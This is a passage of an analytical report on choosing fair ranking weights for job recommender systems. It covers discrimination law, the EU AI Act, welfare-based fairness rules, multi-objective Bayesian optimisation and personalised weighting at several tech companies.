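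The settlement also had a different goal, because it required Meta to make the audiences for an advertisement more alike, while group-specific weights would make the groups' job lists less alike. Much of the research on job recommenders shares Meta's goal. *Fairness of recommender systems in the recruitment domain* (Kumar, Grosz and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies of job recommenders. Three use demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a given result. Parity in the jobs shown would be the wrong target if the groups really wanted different jobs.

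Equal delivery can also make everyone worse off. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the settlement's terms let Meta reduce disparities by showing opportunities to fewer people. In their tests, the system reduced the disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in Europe

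EU and UK law distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule or practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Under both systems, a defendant generally cannot justify direct discrimination by showing a legitimate aim, except where the characteristic is age.

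EU and British discrimination law probably covers job sites more clearly than Title VII does. The EU directives cover access to employment and vocational guidance, and Britain's Equality Act 2010 expressly covers services for finding people work.

As in the United States, a kind motive is no defence in Britain. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, which meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The House of Lords found direct discrimination, even though the council had only wanted to help pensioners. The EU's Court of Justice has also been wary of treating men and women differently based on averages, even accurate ones. In its *Test-Achats* ruling (2011), it struck down an exception that had let insurers use statistics to charge them different premiums.

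A site with group-specific weights could still argue that different treatment isn't less favourable treatment if everyone gets a better list. That argument might work, but only for users whose tastes match their group's.

When a site uses one set of weights for all users, without group data, European law may offer users more protection than US law does. Users would need to show a particular disadvantage, which could perhaps include consistently worse recommendations as well as a lower selection rate. The site would then have to justify its weights, which would be harder if a test showed that other weights would achieve its aim nearly as well with less harm.

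Two equality bodies have decided related cases. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook had discriminated indirectly by sex in how it showed job advertisements, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. These decisions don't have the force of court judgments. They also dealt with how advertisements were delivered to men and women, and didn't assess the weights in a ranking formula separately.

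The best legal argument for group-specific weights is that they are a form of positive action. EU law allows some measures to help an underrepresented sex or make up for career disadvantages. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected automatic priority for women over equally qualified men, but in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted reserved training places and interviews for women in fields where they were underrepresented. Showing someone a better list of vacancies is more like offering them an interview than a job, because nobody has been hired yet.

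Section 158 of the UK's Equality Act allows proportionate measures where an organisation reasonably thinks that people who share a characteristic have different needs. That is almost exactly the argument for giving each group its own weights. The site would need evidence that the needs differed, though, and separate weights might not be proportionate if an improved single set did almost as well. A stricter rule applies when an employer chooses between candidates.

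### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that place targeted job advertisements. Some listed systems can be exempt from this classification if they pose no significant risk, but not if they profile individuals. A personalised job recommender will therefore often be high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks, check training data for biases and provide for human oversight, but the act doesn't prescribe any ranking weights.

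Under the act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for recruitment and similar uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

The act also allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This exception suits a site that compares outcomes by ethnic group and then picks one weighting for everyone, but not a site with group-specific weights, which would need each user's ethnicity at every visit.

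The EU's general data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive data, but not sex or age, so a site can compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data. Guesses about the sensitive traits probably count as sensitive too, since the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can be sensitive if they indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. The UK has an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity, but it doesn't cover data that an organisation uses to make decisions about particular people, so it allows a site to compare groups but not to give them separate weights.

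### People who differ from their group

Even if separate weights for each group were lawful, they would treat some people according to a stereotype. Suppose 30% of minority users actually have the majority's ideal weights. If the site shows job B to the whole group, each of the other 70% gains 0.039 compared with seeing job A, but each of the 30% loses 0.066, about a third of what A was worth to them. The group's average still rises from 0.105 to about 0.113, so a fairness report would show an improvement.

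Such people may well be common. If ideal weights vary within groups as much as losses did in the French simulation, group-specific weights would be wrong for many users.

Separate weights could also become self-confirming. A woman who sees mostly nearby, lower-paid jobs can apply only for those, and her applications then appear to confirm what the site assumed about women. Using one set of weights for everyone can also serve her badly, but not because of her sex. Some users would reasonably care about that difference even if their lists were no better.

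A site could reduce the problem by letting people change their own weights, or by using narrower groups, such as women with young children. Narrower groups fit individuals better, but the site would have to ask more personal questions and estimate each set of weights from fewer users.

### Collecting the data

Group-specific weights also require the site to know or guess every user's group, and even fairly good guesses can cause a lot of harm. With the usual 80/20 split, a site that guessed correctly for 90% of each group would label 26% of users as minority members, and nearly a third of those would belong to the majority. Compared with showing everyone job A, the losses to these mislabelled users would cancel about three quarters of the gains to correctly labelled minority users.

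Asking people directly would be more accurate, but few may answer, as LinkedIn's records show. Job seekers have good reason to be careful, because they can't easily check whether an employer will see their answer, and a leak could expose their religion or health.

A site that only compares groups needs much less data. It can survey a sample of volunteers, keep their answers apart from the live system and delete them after the test. But a site that collects nothing can't find out whether its weights harm a group.

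EEOC commissioners are now divided by the same argument over data about employees. In July 2026 the agency voted two to one to propose ending the reports on race and sex that many employers file. It called them unnecessary and potentially unconstitutional, according to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026). The law firm Seyfarth reports that Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting the data, partly because employers and investigators need them to look for disparate impact.

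Colorado will require employers to report such data from July 2027 even if the federal requirement ends, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. These rules cover employers' own workforces, so they don't require or forbid a job site to ask its users about race or sex.

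## Can one shared weighting be chosen more fairly?

A site can choose one set of weights for everyone more fairly by maximising something other than average utility across users. Several rules give a small group more influence. Hsu and colleagues have adapted standard optimisation software to look for weights that do well on both average utility and equality, but they tested it only in simulations. If two groups want different weights, no shared weighting can be ideal for both. Choosing weights by their effect on groups is also legally disputed in the United States, though it is probably safer than giving each group its own weights.

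### What should the site maximise?

In the two-job example, job A is worth 0.196 to a majority user and 0.066 to a minority user, while job B is worth 0.130 and 0.105. Four simple rules split evenly between them:

| What the site maximises | Job A | Job B | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all users (80/20) | 0.170 | 0.125 | A |
| Average of the two groups, counted equally | 0.131 | 0.118 | A |
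| Utility of the worse-off group | 0.066 | 0.105 | B |
| Product of the two groups' utilities | 0.0129 | 0.0137 | B |

Counting the groups equally isn't enough to change the result, because a majority user gains more from A (0.066) than a minority user loses (0.039).

The third rule, maximin, is associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It is severe enough to cut the majority's utility from 0.196 to 0.070 in order to raise the minority's from 0.066 to 0.067. It also ranks two weightings equally if both give the minority 0.105, even if the majority gets 0.130 from one and 0.200 from the other. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes a version called leximin, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off person.

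Economists call the product of utilities Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining. Changes in it depend on the proportional change in each group's utility. Moving from A to B raises the minority's utility by 59% and cuts the majority's by 34%. Since 1.59 × 0.66 is slightly more than 1, B has slightly higher Nash welfare.

These rules belong to one family, which *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) writes as

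(average of u^p)^(1/p)

where u is each party's utility and a lower p means a stronger dislike of inequality. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it ranks options as the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off. In the two-job example, with the groups counted equally, the better job changes from A to B when p drops below about 0.19.

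If the site counts users equally instead of groups, it chooses B only when p is below about −1.9. Whether the site counts groups or people therefore matters at least as much as which rule it uses. Even the product leads to A if the site multiplies the utilities of all its users and more than 53% of them are in the click-leaning group.

LinkedIn already has a measure from this family. Saint-Jacques and colleagues apply the Atkinson index to individual users, and the average multiplied by (1 − index) equals the formula above with p = 1 − ε. When ε is 0.5, p is also 0.5, so a decision-maker with that value would still choose A.

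### What the rules assume about units

Some of these rules give different answers under the four units of utility compared earlier, although the groups' preferences stay the same:

| Unit | Equal average of groups | Worse-off group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights add up to 1 | A | B | B |
| One application = 1 | A | B | B |
| One click = 1 | B | A | B |
| User's best job = 1 | B | B | B |

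The average varies because adding utilities requires a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that maximin instead requires comparable levels of utility, because the site has to know which group is worse off. When one click counts as 1 for everyone, the majority appears to be worse off, so maximin protects the majority.

The product gives the same answer in every row because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant multiplies both jobs' products by that constant. This is an advantage for a recommender, since nobody knows the right units. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives scale invariance as a reason to use Nash welfare, but describes only the weaker property, shared by the ordinary average, that multiplying everybody's utility by the same constant changes nothing.

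The product does depend on where zero is. Suppose majority users would get 0.02 of utility from interesting browsing on another site anyway, and the company counts only what its own site adds. The majority's utilities become 0.176 for A and 0.110 for B, the products become 0.01162 and 0.01155, and A wins. A company that uses this rule would have to decide what users would have without the site, and in a close case that decision could determine which weighting wins.

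The product rule can also leave some people worse off when better options are added. *Operational Research* (2023) mentions this as a weakness that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule addresses. That rule gives everyone the same fraction of their best possible outcome and makes that fraction as large as possible. It suits a site that can measure how well each group does under its own ideal weights. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) notes that the rule apparently has no adjustable version, so a company that found it reduced efficiency too much couldn't apply a weaker form.

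### Taking turns

The site could also alternate between a click weight above 0.29, which puts A first, and one below 0.29, which puts B first. If it chose between them at random on each visit, it wouldn't need to know anyone's group.

| Share of visits that show A | Majority utility | Minority utility | Average over users | Majority, % of best | Minority, % of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.196 | 0.066 | 0.170 | 100% | 63% |
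| 80% | 0.183 | 0.074 | 0.161 | 93% | 70% |
| 50% | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.148 | 83% | 81% |
| 36% | 0.154 | 0.091 | 0.141 | 78% | 87% |
| 0% | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 66% | 100% |

Showing each job half the time gives both groups more than 80% of what their best job is worth. The product of the two groups' utilities is highest when A appears on 36% of visits. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would show A on about 48% of visits, which gives each group 82% of what its best job is worth. Maximin would never show A, since the minority is worse off than the majority at every mixture.

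In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) defend taking turns as fair in itself. In their version, each of N parties controls an equal share of the decisions and uses it to choose its favourite option. Each party gets at least 1/N of its best possible utility, because its favourite is chosen at least that fraction of the time. With two groups this guarantees only half, but the groups do much better here because each gets some value from the other's favourite job.

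Caiata and colleagues give the example of two children in a car. One always gets the second-best seat, while the other alternates between the front seat and the worst one. The totals may be equal, but only one child ever sits in front. They think this matters because people care about having a say as well as about results. That argument is more convincing for children in a car than for users of a job site, who don't know that anyone else has a different list. The theory also doesn't settle whether each group or each person should have an equal say. The site would show A on half of visits if each group had an equal say, and on 80% if each person did.

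Alternating between two jobs can serve both groups better than always recommending a compromise. Job C, the earlier example of a job that no set of weights ranks first, is worth 0.148 to the majority and 0.083 to the minority. Both groups do better if the site alternates equally between jobs A and B.

On a site with many closely matched jobs, a compromise weighting is likely to do better than alternating. Under the squared losses used earlier, switching between the two groups' ideal click weights, 0.6 and 0.1, gives each group an average loss of 0.125, while always using 0.35 gives each a loss of 0.0625. The compromise also keeps the list more stable from one visit to the next.

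### Searching for average utility and equality together

A company that has settled on one rule can score each weighting by that rule and use an ordinary Bayesian optimiser to search for the best one. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) does this for group decisions such as travel plans. Its method orders people from worst-off to best-off and gives each person ρ times as much weight as the one before. At ρ = 1 everyone counts equally, and near 0 only the worst-off person counts. Applied to the two groups, the method picks job B if ρ is below 0.59, which means the worse-off group has to count more than about 1.7 times as much as the other.

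Hsu and colleagues don't combine the goals into one number. They search for weights that do well on average utility and on DER, the measure of how equal the groups' averages are, rescaled so that 1 means equal. They prefer DER to the plain utility gap partly because the gap can't compare more than two groups. Their method works as follows:

1. Try a few weightings and record the average utility and DER score for each.
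2. Fit a statistical model to each measure, as in ordinary Bayesian optimisation.
3. Find the Pareto frontier, which consists of the tested weightings that no other tested weighting beats on both measures.
4. Look for untried weightings that seem likely to push the frontier outwards. The software proposes ten.
5. Try the one with the highest expected improvement in DER, add its result to the data and start again from step 2.

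The fourth step uses expected hypervolume improvement. With two measures, the hypervolume is an area. The company first chooses a reference point, a pair of values it would regard as poor. Each weighting on the frontier then defines a rectangle, with the reference point and the weighting's result at opposite corners. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

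Take a reference point with an average utility of 0.10 and a DER score of 0.50. A weighting that shows job A scores 0.170 on average utility and 0.75 on DER, and one that shows job B scores 0.125 and 0.99. Together their rectangles cover 0.0235. Suppose a third weighting might score 0.1475 and 0.90, the same as alternating equally between A and B. It doesn't beat either of the others on both measures, but it would fill part of the space between them, adding

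(0.1475 − 0.125) × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.0034

If the models gave this result a 50% chance and predicted no improvement otherwise, the expected hypervolume improvement would be 0.0017. Uncertainty about a weighting can raise its expected hypervolume improvement, just as it can raise ordinary expected improvement.

The search produces a frontier rather than one answer. In the two-job example, both A and B are on it, so somebody still has to decide how much average utility to give up for equality. The method's fifth step favours equality. Hsu and colleagues also tried picking the candidate with the best expected utility improvement, or one at random, and found that picking by DER worked best.

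The frontier can also include bad weightings. One that gave both groups a utility of 0.07 would have a perfect DER score of 1, so B, at 0.99, wouldn't beat it on both measures, even though both groups would be better off with B. A reference point with a high enough average utility would make the search ignore such a weighting. The search could instead use each group's utility as a measure, since B is better on both. With many groups, though, there would be so many measures that the frontier would become hard to search and harder to choose from, whereas DER keeps the number of measures at two.

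### Why not just require a minimum DER score?

A simpler approach would be to maximise average utility subject to a minimum DER score. The usual method values each untried weighting at

expected improvement in average utility × probability of meeting the minimum

Hsu and colleagues reject this formula because multiplying the terms is valid only if average utility and DER are independent. They aren't, because both come from the same group averages. If most gains in the average come from helping the majority, the outcomes that improve it most are also the most likely to fail the DER test, and the formula will overrate weightings that produce those outcomes.

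They also point out that the minimum is hard to choose. In the two-job example, a minimum of 0.75 would let the site show A, but 0.76 would not. Nothing about DER makes either number more reasonable, and Hsu and colleagues say a business would rather improve both measures anyway.

The first objection is a technical problem that a joint model of the two measures could solve. The second is stronger, but their own method only postpones the choice. It lets people see the available trade-offs first, but picking a point on the frontier still means deciding how much inequality to accept. The advantage of a fixed minimum is that a company can commit to it before it knows what it will have to give up.

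Fixed limits can work in practice. *ACT* (2025) describes a recommender method, already in production, that keeps secondary metrics above set limits while changing the system's settings as little as possible. The method applies to secondary metrics in general, so a job site could presumably use the average result for a small group as one of them.

### What the simulations found

Hsu and colleagues tested their method on the four datasets mentioned earlier. Three are public and contain film ratings (MovieLens), clothing purchases (ModCloth) and purchases of electronic goods (Electronics), while the fourth is synthetic. In each dataset, one group had 80% of the users and the other had 20%, and the two groups had different simulated ideal weights.

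In each round, the program took a batch of users, fetched 20 items for each, and ranked the items with the weights under test. It then calculated the top item's utility to each user from the user's recorded actions and the ideal weights of the user's group. The researchers ran 20 trials of 20 rounds for each method. They compared their method with random search over the weights and with Bayesian optimisation of average utility alone.

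Their method produced better DER scores than both alternatives on all four datasets, by statistically significant margins, and found the most points on the combined frontier. It performed well overall except on Electronics, where its average utility was slightly lower than random search's. Most weightings gave similar results on that dataset, so there was little to gain from a more sophisticated search. Even the method that optimised only average utility did worse than random search there.

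A slightly lower average doesn't mean that the minority lost. With an 80/20 split and the majority ahead, if the average fell by 1% and the DER score rose from 0.90 to 0.92, the minority would be about 6% better off and the majority about 2% worse off. (These are invented figures.)

The comparison with random search used a simpler problem than a large site may have. With two predictions, the search has only one number to find, the ratio of the weights, and 20 random tries cover the possibilities fairly well. A site with ten predictions would have nine ratios to find, and random search would probably do much worse. That would make a good optimiser more valuable, but the experiments didn't test this.

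The reported averages also cover all the weightings tried during the search, including the exploratory ones. They measure how users would fare while the site was experimenting, which matters on a live site, but not how good the final weights would be. The method is designed to try weightings with high expected DER, so its higher average DER isn't surprising.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers built the conflict between groups into the data. In ModCloth and Electronics, the two actions originally tended to go together, so the researchers reversed one. An item in ModCloth then counted as good on that measure if the user had not viewed it, and an item in Electronics if the user had rated it badly. The researchers argued, reasonably, that a company wouldn't build two models to predict nearly the same thing. But if the actions had still gone together, the same item would often have been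 best for both groups, and the choice of weights would have mattered less.

The researchers made other changes to the MovieLens data. They invented unwatched films for each user and used a model to guess whether the user would have liked them. They also scrambled the gender labels so that men and women with the same features would behave alike, as their theory assumes. This removed from the data any real difference in how men and women responded to similar films.

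The experiments show that the method can find fairer weights when groups want different things, but they don't show how often real groups differ in this way. The method was not tested on a live site. In the simulations, the optimiser received each group's true utility, calculated with that group's ideal weights. A real job site couldn't observe this and would have to use something it can measure, such as return visits or hires, which would be a much less reliable signal.

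### Protecting the worst-served groups

Other recent work concentrates on the groups that a recommender serves worst. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, calculate how far each group's recommendations fall short of the best lists its members could have had. They then use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average shortfall among the worst-off groups. A setting called α determines how many groups count. With ten groups, CVaR covers all ten at α = 0, the worst two at α = 0.8, and only the worst one as α approaches 1.

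This measure avoids the problem of units because it compares each person's outcome with the one from their own best list. In the two-job example, the minority loses 37% of its best outcome if A is shown, and the majority loses 34% if B is shown. With α at 0.5 or more, B is slightly better than A by CVaR, but showing A on 48% of visits would be much better than always showing either job, because it would cut the largest loss to 18%.

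Seputis and colleagues ran simulations on film ratings, Amazon reviews and synthetic data, with 9 to 18 groups of users. Most groups were based on tastes, such as favourite film genres, rather than demographics. When the system maximised average utility, or the utility of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups received recommendations 20–40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. Minimising CVaR narrowed these differences and, they report, did not meaningfully harm other groups.

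Protecting the worst-off individual didn't protect the worst-off group, probably because one person who is very hard to please can determine the whole result. Once the system has done what it can for that person, the rule doesn't require it to help a large group that is doing only slightly better.

These results don't apply directly to the choice of weights. The simulated system chose a separate list for each user, so users' interests conflicted only because the system also had to give every seller or artist a minimum amount of exposure, which meant showing some users items they liked less. At the strictest exposure requirement, with ten recommendations per user, average utility fell by 15–25%. A job site that promised every employer some visibility would face a similar trade-off, in addition to any disagreement about clicks and applications.

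A related method, group distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model with extra emphasis on whichever group its predictions are least accurate for. *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?* (2025) cites a recommender that used this method to help people who prefer less popular items, although the paper's own method applies it to groups of words rather than users. The method can help a group that gets poor predictions, but it would have nothing to correct in the two-job example, where the predictions are equally accurate for both groups.

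The closest mathematical match to shared weights comes from research on bandits, which are programs that learn by repeatedly choosing an option and seeing the result. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), each party weights several outcomes in its own way, as the two groups do with clicks and applications. The program learns how often to choose each option to maximise the product of the parties' utilities. With perfect information about the two jobs, it would show A on 36% of visits. But it learns from the value each party receives, which is hard to measure on a job site.

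### What no shared weighting can do

If the groups' ideal click weights are 0.6 and 0.1, any shared weight has to be wrong for at least one of them. With squared losses and an 80/20 split, the choices look like this:

| Shared click weight | Loss per majority user | Loss per minority user | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, the majority's ideal | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, the best average | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
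| 0.35, halfway | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Counting the two groups equally and minimising the larger of their losses both give a shared weight of 0.35. Compared with the weight that minimises average loss, this cuts the minority's loss by 61%, but it multiplies the majority's by more than six and raises the average by 56%. Giving each group its own weight would reduce every loss in the table to zero.

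No other shared weight brings the larger of the two losses below 0.0625. This is a quarter of what the minority would lose under the majority's ideal weights, and the fraction is the same however far apart the two ideals are. A fairer shared weighting can therefore remove at most three quarters of the larger loss.

That weighting is also harder to find than the one with the best average, because the site needs reliable results for the smaller group. In the Instagram experiments described earlier, the margin of error on visits for a group with 20% of users would be about ±0.045%, nearly as large as the biggest difference between versions. For a group with 2% of users, it would be about ±0.14%.

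This affects DER especially strongly. For two groups, Friedberg and colleagues estimate the variance of a measured DER score as

16(u₁ − u₂)² / (n(u₁ + u₂)⁶) × (u₂²σ₁²/p₁ + u₁²σ₂²/p₂)

where n is the number of users, and u, σ² and p are each group's average, variance and share of users. Small groups add more noise because the formula divides each group's variance by its share. If everyone sees job A and individual results vary equally in both groups, the minority makes up 20% of users but produces 97% of the variance in the score.

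The formula also gives a variance of zero when the two averages are equal. Real measurements are still noisy at that point, so the formula underestimates the variance as the search nears its goal. A site would need a slower method, such as resampling its data, to check whether the last few improvements were real.

Rules that protect the worst-off group have a different problem with noise. Suppose ten groups all have a true average utility of 0.10, and the site measures each with a standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 0.069 on average, so some group will seem to be doing 31% worse than it really is, and it may be a different group in the next test. An optimiser could spend weeks changing the weights to help whichever group happened to get the lowest measurement. Bayesian optimisation reduces this risk because its model combines results from similar weightings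 instead of relying on each test alone. A lower α in CVaR would also help, by averaging over several groups, but it would give less protection to the group that was really worst off.

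## Can the weights fit each person without using group membership?

A site could give people different weights without recording their sex, age or race, either by inferring the weights from each person's behaviour or by letting people choose their own. Companies already infer such settings for social feeds, notifications and shopping, and most report small gains in visits, viewing time or purchases. But the companies picked those outcomes, so the gains don't show that the settings match what each person values. People can express what they value more directly by choosing their own weights, though this only helps those who use the option.

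### Finding people who respond differently

LinkedIn's notification limits, mentioned earlier, show how a company can personalise a setting by experiment. Every member originally had the same daily cap. More notifications bring more visits, but they also lead some people to ignore notifications or switch them off. *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* describes how LinkedIn replaced the single cap:

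1. For two weeks, LinkedIn gave small random samples of members different caps. It recorded their visits, their clicks on notifications and how often they switched notifications off.
2. A program called a causal tree looked for questions that separated members whose visits responded strongly to the cap from members whose visits didn't. (An ordinary decision tree would separate frequent visitors from rare ones.) The questions could concern country, language, job title, past activity or number of connections. Each final branch of the tree is a cohort.
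3. An optimiser assigned caps to the cohorts. If x is the probability that a cohort gets a particular cap, the optimiser maximises the sum of x × (effect on visits) over all cohorts and caps. The same sum for each of the other metrics has to stay within a set limit.

Take two equally large cohorts with the same starting figures. A higher cap raises visits by 4% and switch-offs by 1% in the first, but raises visits by 1% and switch-offs by 15% in the second. If everyone gets the higher cap, visits rise by 2.5% and switch-offs by 8%. If only the first cohort gets it, visits rise by 2% and switch-offs by 0.5%. (These figures are invented.)

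LinkedIn compared its learned cohorts with two hand-made versions, in which staff grouped members by how often they visited and picked the caps themselves. The changes are relative to the single cap:

| | Learned cohorts | Hand-made cohorts, higher caps | Hand-made cohorts, lower caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | +1.39% | +1.31% | +0.54% |
| Notifications sent | +1.64% | +6.62% | +3.07% |
| Click-through rate on notifications | −1.24% | −1.73% | −1.18% |
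| Notifications switched off | No significant change | +9.23% | No significant change |

The learned cohorts increased visits slightly more than the best hand-made version did, with only a quarter as many extra notifications and no significant rise in the number of people turning notifications off.

LinkedIn fitted the caps to cohorts, or groups of similar members, rather than to individuals. In its simulations, estimating the effect separately for each member worked better when the data had little noise. As noise increased, estimating by cohort became just as accurate, and it was sometimes better when the data were very noisy. The real responses were very noisy, so the engineers used cohorts and chose a version of the tree that gave more certain estimates. When there is too little data to find any differences, the method uses one setting for everyone.

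A job site could randomise its ranking weights and look for cohorts in the same way, but this would probably be harder. Someone who gets too many notifications can switch them off, which gives LinkedIn a clear signal. Job seekers have no equivalent way to complain that a site gives clicks too much weight.

The paper suggests that this approach could help under-represented groups, because an average mostly reflects the majority's response. But it doesn't report results for any demographic group, so the test can't confirm that the approach helps them.

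Cohorts couldn't help the minority in the two-job example. Hsu and colleagues assume that users in both groups have the same features, so no question about those features would separate them. The method works only if people who want different weights also differ in something the site records.

### Comparing people with their own habits

Instagram uses the same weights for everyone but adds terms that compare a prediction with the viewer's own past behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that a viewer's predicted chance of liking a post had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer liked posts in general. People who like posts often therefore tend to get higher predictions, and higher predictions usually also differ more from post to post, so likes have more influence over these people's feeds.

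One of the new terms can be written as

extra term = p × odds(p) / (odds(p) + odds(b))

where p is the predicted probability of an action, b is the viewer's usual rate for that action, and odds(x) = x / (1 − x). The fraction is one half when the prediction equals the viewer's usual rate, and it approaches 1 as the prediction rises far above that rate. Simply subtracting b from p wouldn't work, because b is the same for every post in the viewer's feed. Subtracting it would lower all the scores equally and leave the order unchanged.

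Suppose a job site used such a term for applications. It gives clicks a weight of 1, applications a weight of 2 and the new term a weight of 1. As in the two-job example, job A has a 30% chance of a click and a 4% chance of an application, and job B has 15% and 10%. Two users have these same predictions but different histories:

| Share of jobs the user usually applies for | Score of job A | Score of job B | First in the list |
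|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.407 | 0.434 | B |
| 20% | 0.386 | 0.381 | A |

Without the extra term, A would score 0.38 and B 0.35 for both users. The term moves B to the top for the user who rarely applies, because a 10% chance of an application is unusually high for that person but below average for the other user.

This changes the balance between clicks and applications for each person, but not necessarily in the direction that person wants, because the term doesn't account for why someone rarely applies. Someone who is content in her job and just likes to browse would now see B, although A suits her better. Someone who has little free time to apply would also see B, which does suit her.

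It could also affect groups differently without using group data. Women on LinkedIn were less likely than men to apply for a job they had viewed, so a term like this would tend to shift women's lists towards applications, given the same predictions. That might help or harm women, depending on why they apply less.

In its main ablation study, Instagram tested one viewer-habit term, for sharing posts outside the app. Adding it to a formula that already included the ordinary prediction raised sessions by 0.041% and outside shares by 21%. But the formula replaces a past sharing rate of zero with a small fixed value. Since the viewer's rate was zero for most of the posts shown, the term usually just gives sharing some extra weight. Chen and colleagues doubt that raising the ordinary weight would have worked as well, because in their earlier tests viewer-habit terms consistently increased sessions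 where plain weight increases did not.

More data about habits doesn't always improve results. Similar terms for likes and comments, which have much more history, never produced a stable gain in the main feed. But terms based on viewers' like rates raised sessions on Instagram's Reels tab by 0.083% in one launch and 0.075% in another.

### Weights that change from visit to visit

Pinterest lets a model choose new weights every time someone loads the home feed. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), the model adjusts two weights, one for saving a post and one for viewing related posts, and the company fixes the rest. Each of the two has seven possible values, which makes 49 combinations.

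To collect training data, Pinterest served some requests with a randomly chosen combination. The model then learned how likely each combination was to lead to at least one save, and to at least one view of a related post. It uses the person's profile, recent actions and device, and the time of the request. For each new request, it picks the combination with the highest value of

α × chance of a related view + (1 − α) × chance of a save

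In live tests, the system raised successful sessions, one of Pinterest's core measures of engagement, by 0.13%. That is about a tenth of the gain in visits from LinkedIn's personal notification caps. If the two outcomes are equally noisy, detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many users. A small job site would struggle to learn personal weights this way.

The weights vary from person to person, but the number α still sets the same balance between saves and related views for everyone. Pinterest's staff choose α by looking at the trade-offs that different values produce, and they can change it without retraining the model.

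In Hsu and colleagues' simple model, personal weights of this kind would bring no improvement. Their lemma shows that if the predictions are calibrated and only the top item matters, ranking by a fixed mix of outcomes for every user maximises that mix. Pinterest's gain presumably comes from things that model leaves out, such as prediction errors that vary between users or the combined effect of a whole page of posts. A job site could use the same method to get closer to the mix of clicks and applications the company wants without getting closer to what a particular job seeker wants.

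The Chinese video app Kuaishou also learns personal weights for its shopping search. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRADE*, describe a model that sets four weights for each search, on predicted clicks, conversions, orders and sales value. The model sees the user's profile, past behaviour and search terms, but nothing about the items. For each past search, the training program samples 20 sets of weights close to the model's current choice. It scores each set mainly by how highly it would have ranked the items the user clicked on or bought, and calculates

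advantage = (score − average score of the 20) / standard deviation of the 20 scores

The program then makes sets with a positive advantage more likely. In a two-week test, the new weights raised the click-through rate by 0.60% and total orders by 1.57% compared with a fixed formula that already made rough adjustments for different populations of users.

Kuaishou's own priorities also shape these weights. The training score includes a small bonus for sets of weights that staff consider sensible, such as those with a high weight on orders, and another for sets that agree with the prediction model. Without the two bonuses, the click-through rate rose by 1.04%, but sales value fell by 0.46%. Kuaishou deployed the version with the bonuses.

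*xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares shared and personal weights more directly, using simulated viewers built from Kuaishou's video data. The viewers watched for an average of 898 seconds per session with the best shared weights found, and 1,089 seconds, or 21% longer, when the same formula used weights that adapted to the user. The adaptive version used a different optimisation method and could also change its weights during a session, so differences between people may explain only part of the gain.

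Cao and colleagues then replaced the weights with a flexible curve for each user and each prediction. In a week-long live test, this raised daily watch time by 0.833% compared with a system that already had personal weights. Neither Kuaishou paper reports results by demographic group, and people who watch for longer aren't necessarily better off.

### A personal blend for job seekers

Some recent work on job recommendation personalises a different weight, which sets how much the job seeker's interest counts relative to the recruiter's. Rus, Mansoury and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Modeling of Candidate and Recruiter Preferences for Fair Two-Sided Job Matching*, score each job as

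a × predicted interest of the job seeker + (1 − a) × predicted interest of the recruiter

and choose a separate value of a for each user. In one version, a small neural network learns the values from users' past interactions with jobs. In another, the system tries every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that best meets a chosen fairness goal. One goal is to recommend German and foreign jobs in proportions closer to those in the user's own history.

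Rus and colleagues tested both versions on data from XING, a German recruitment site. The match score below is the share of three attributes (industry, discipline and seniority) on which the user matches the job.

| | Distance from the user's past mix of countries | Ranking accuracy (NDCG) | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 2.56 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Personal blend, learned from past behaviour | 2.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
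| Personal blend, chosen for the country goal | 1.69 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The blend learned from past behaviour barely changed the results, while the blend with an explicit goal changed them a lot. Choosing a goal for the weight seems to have mattered more than making it personal.

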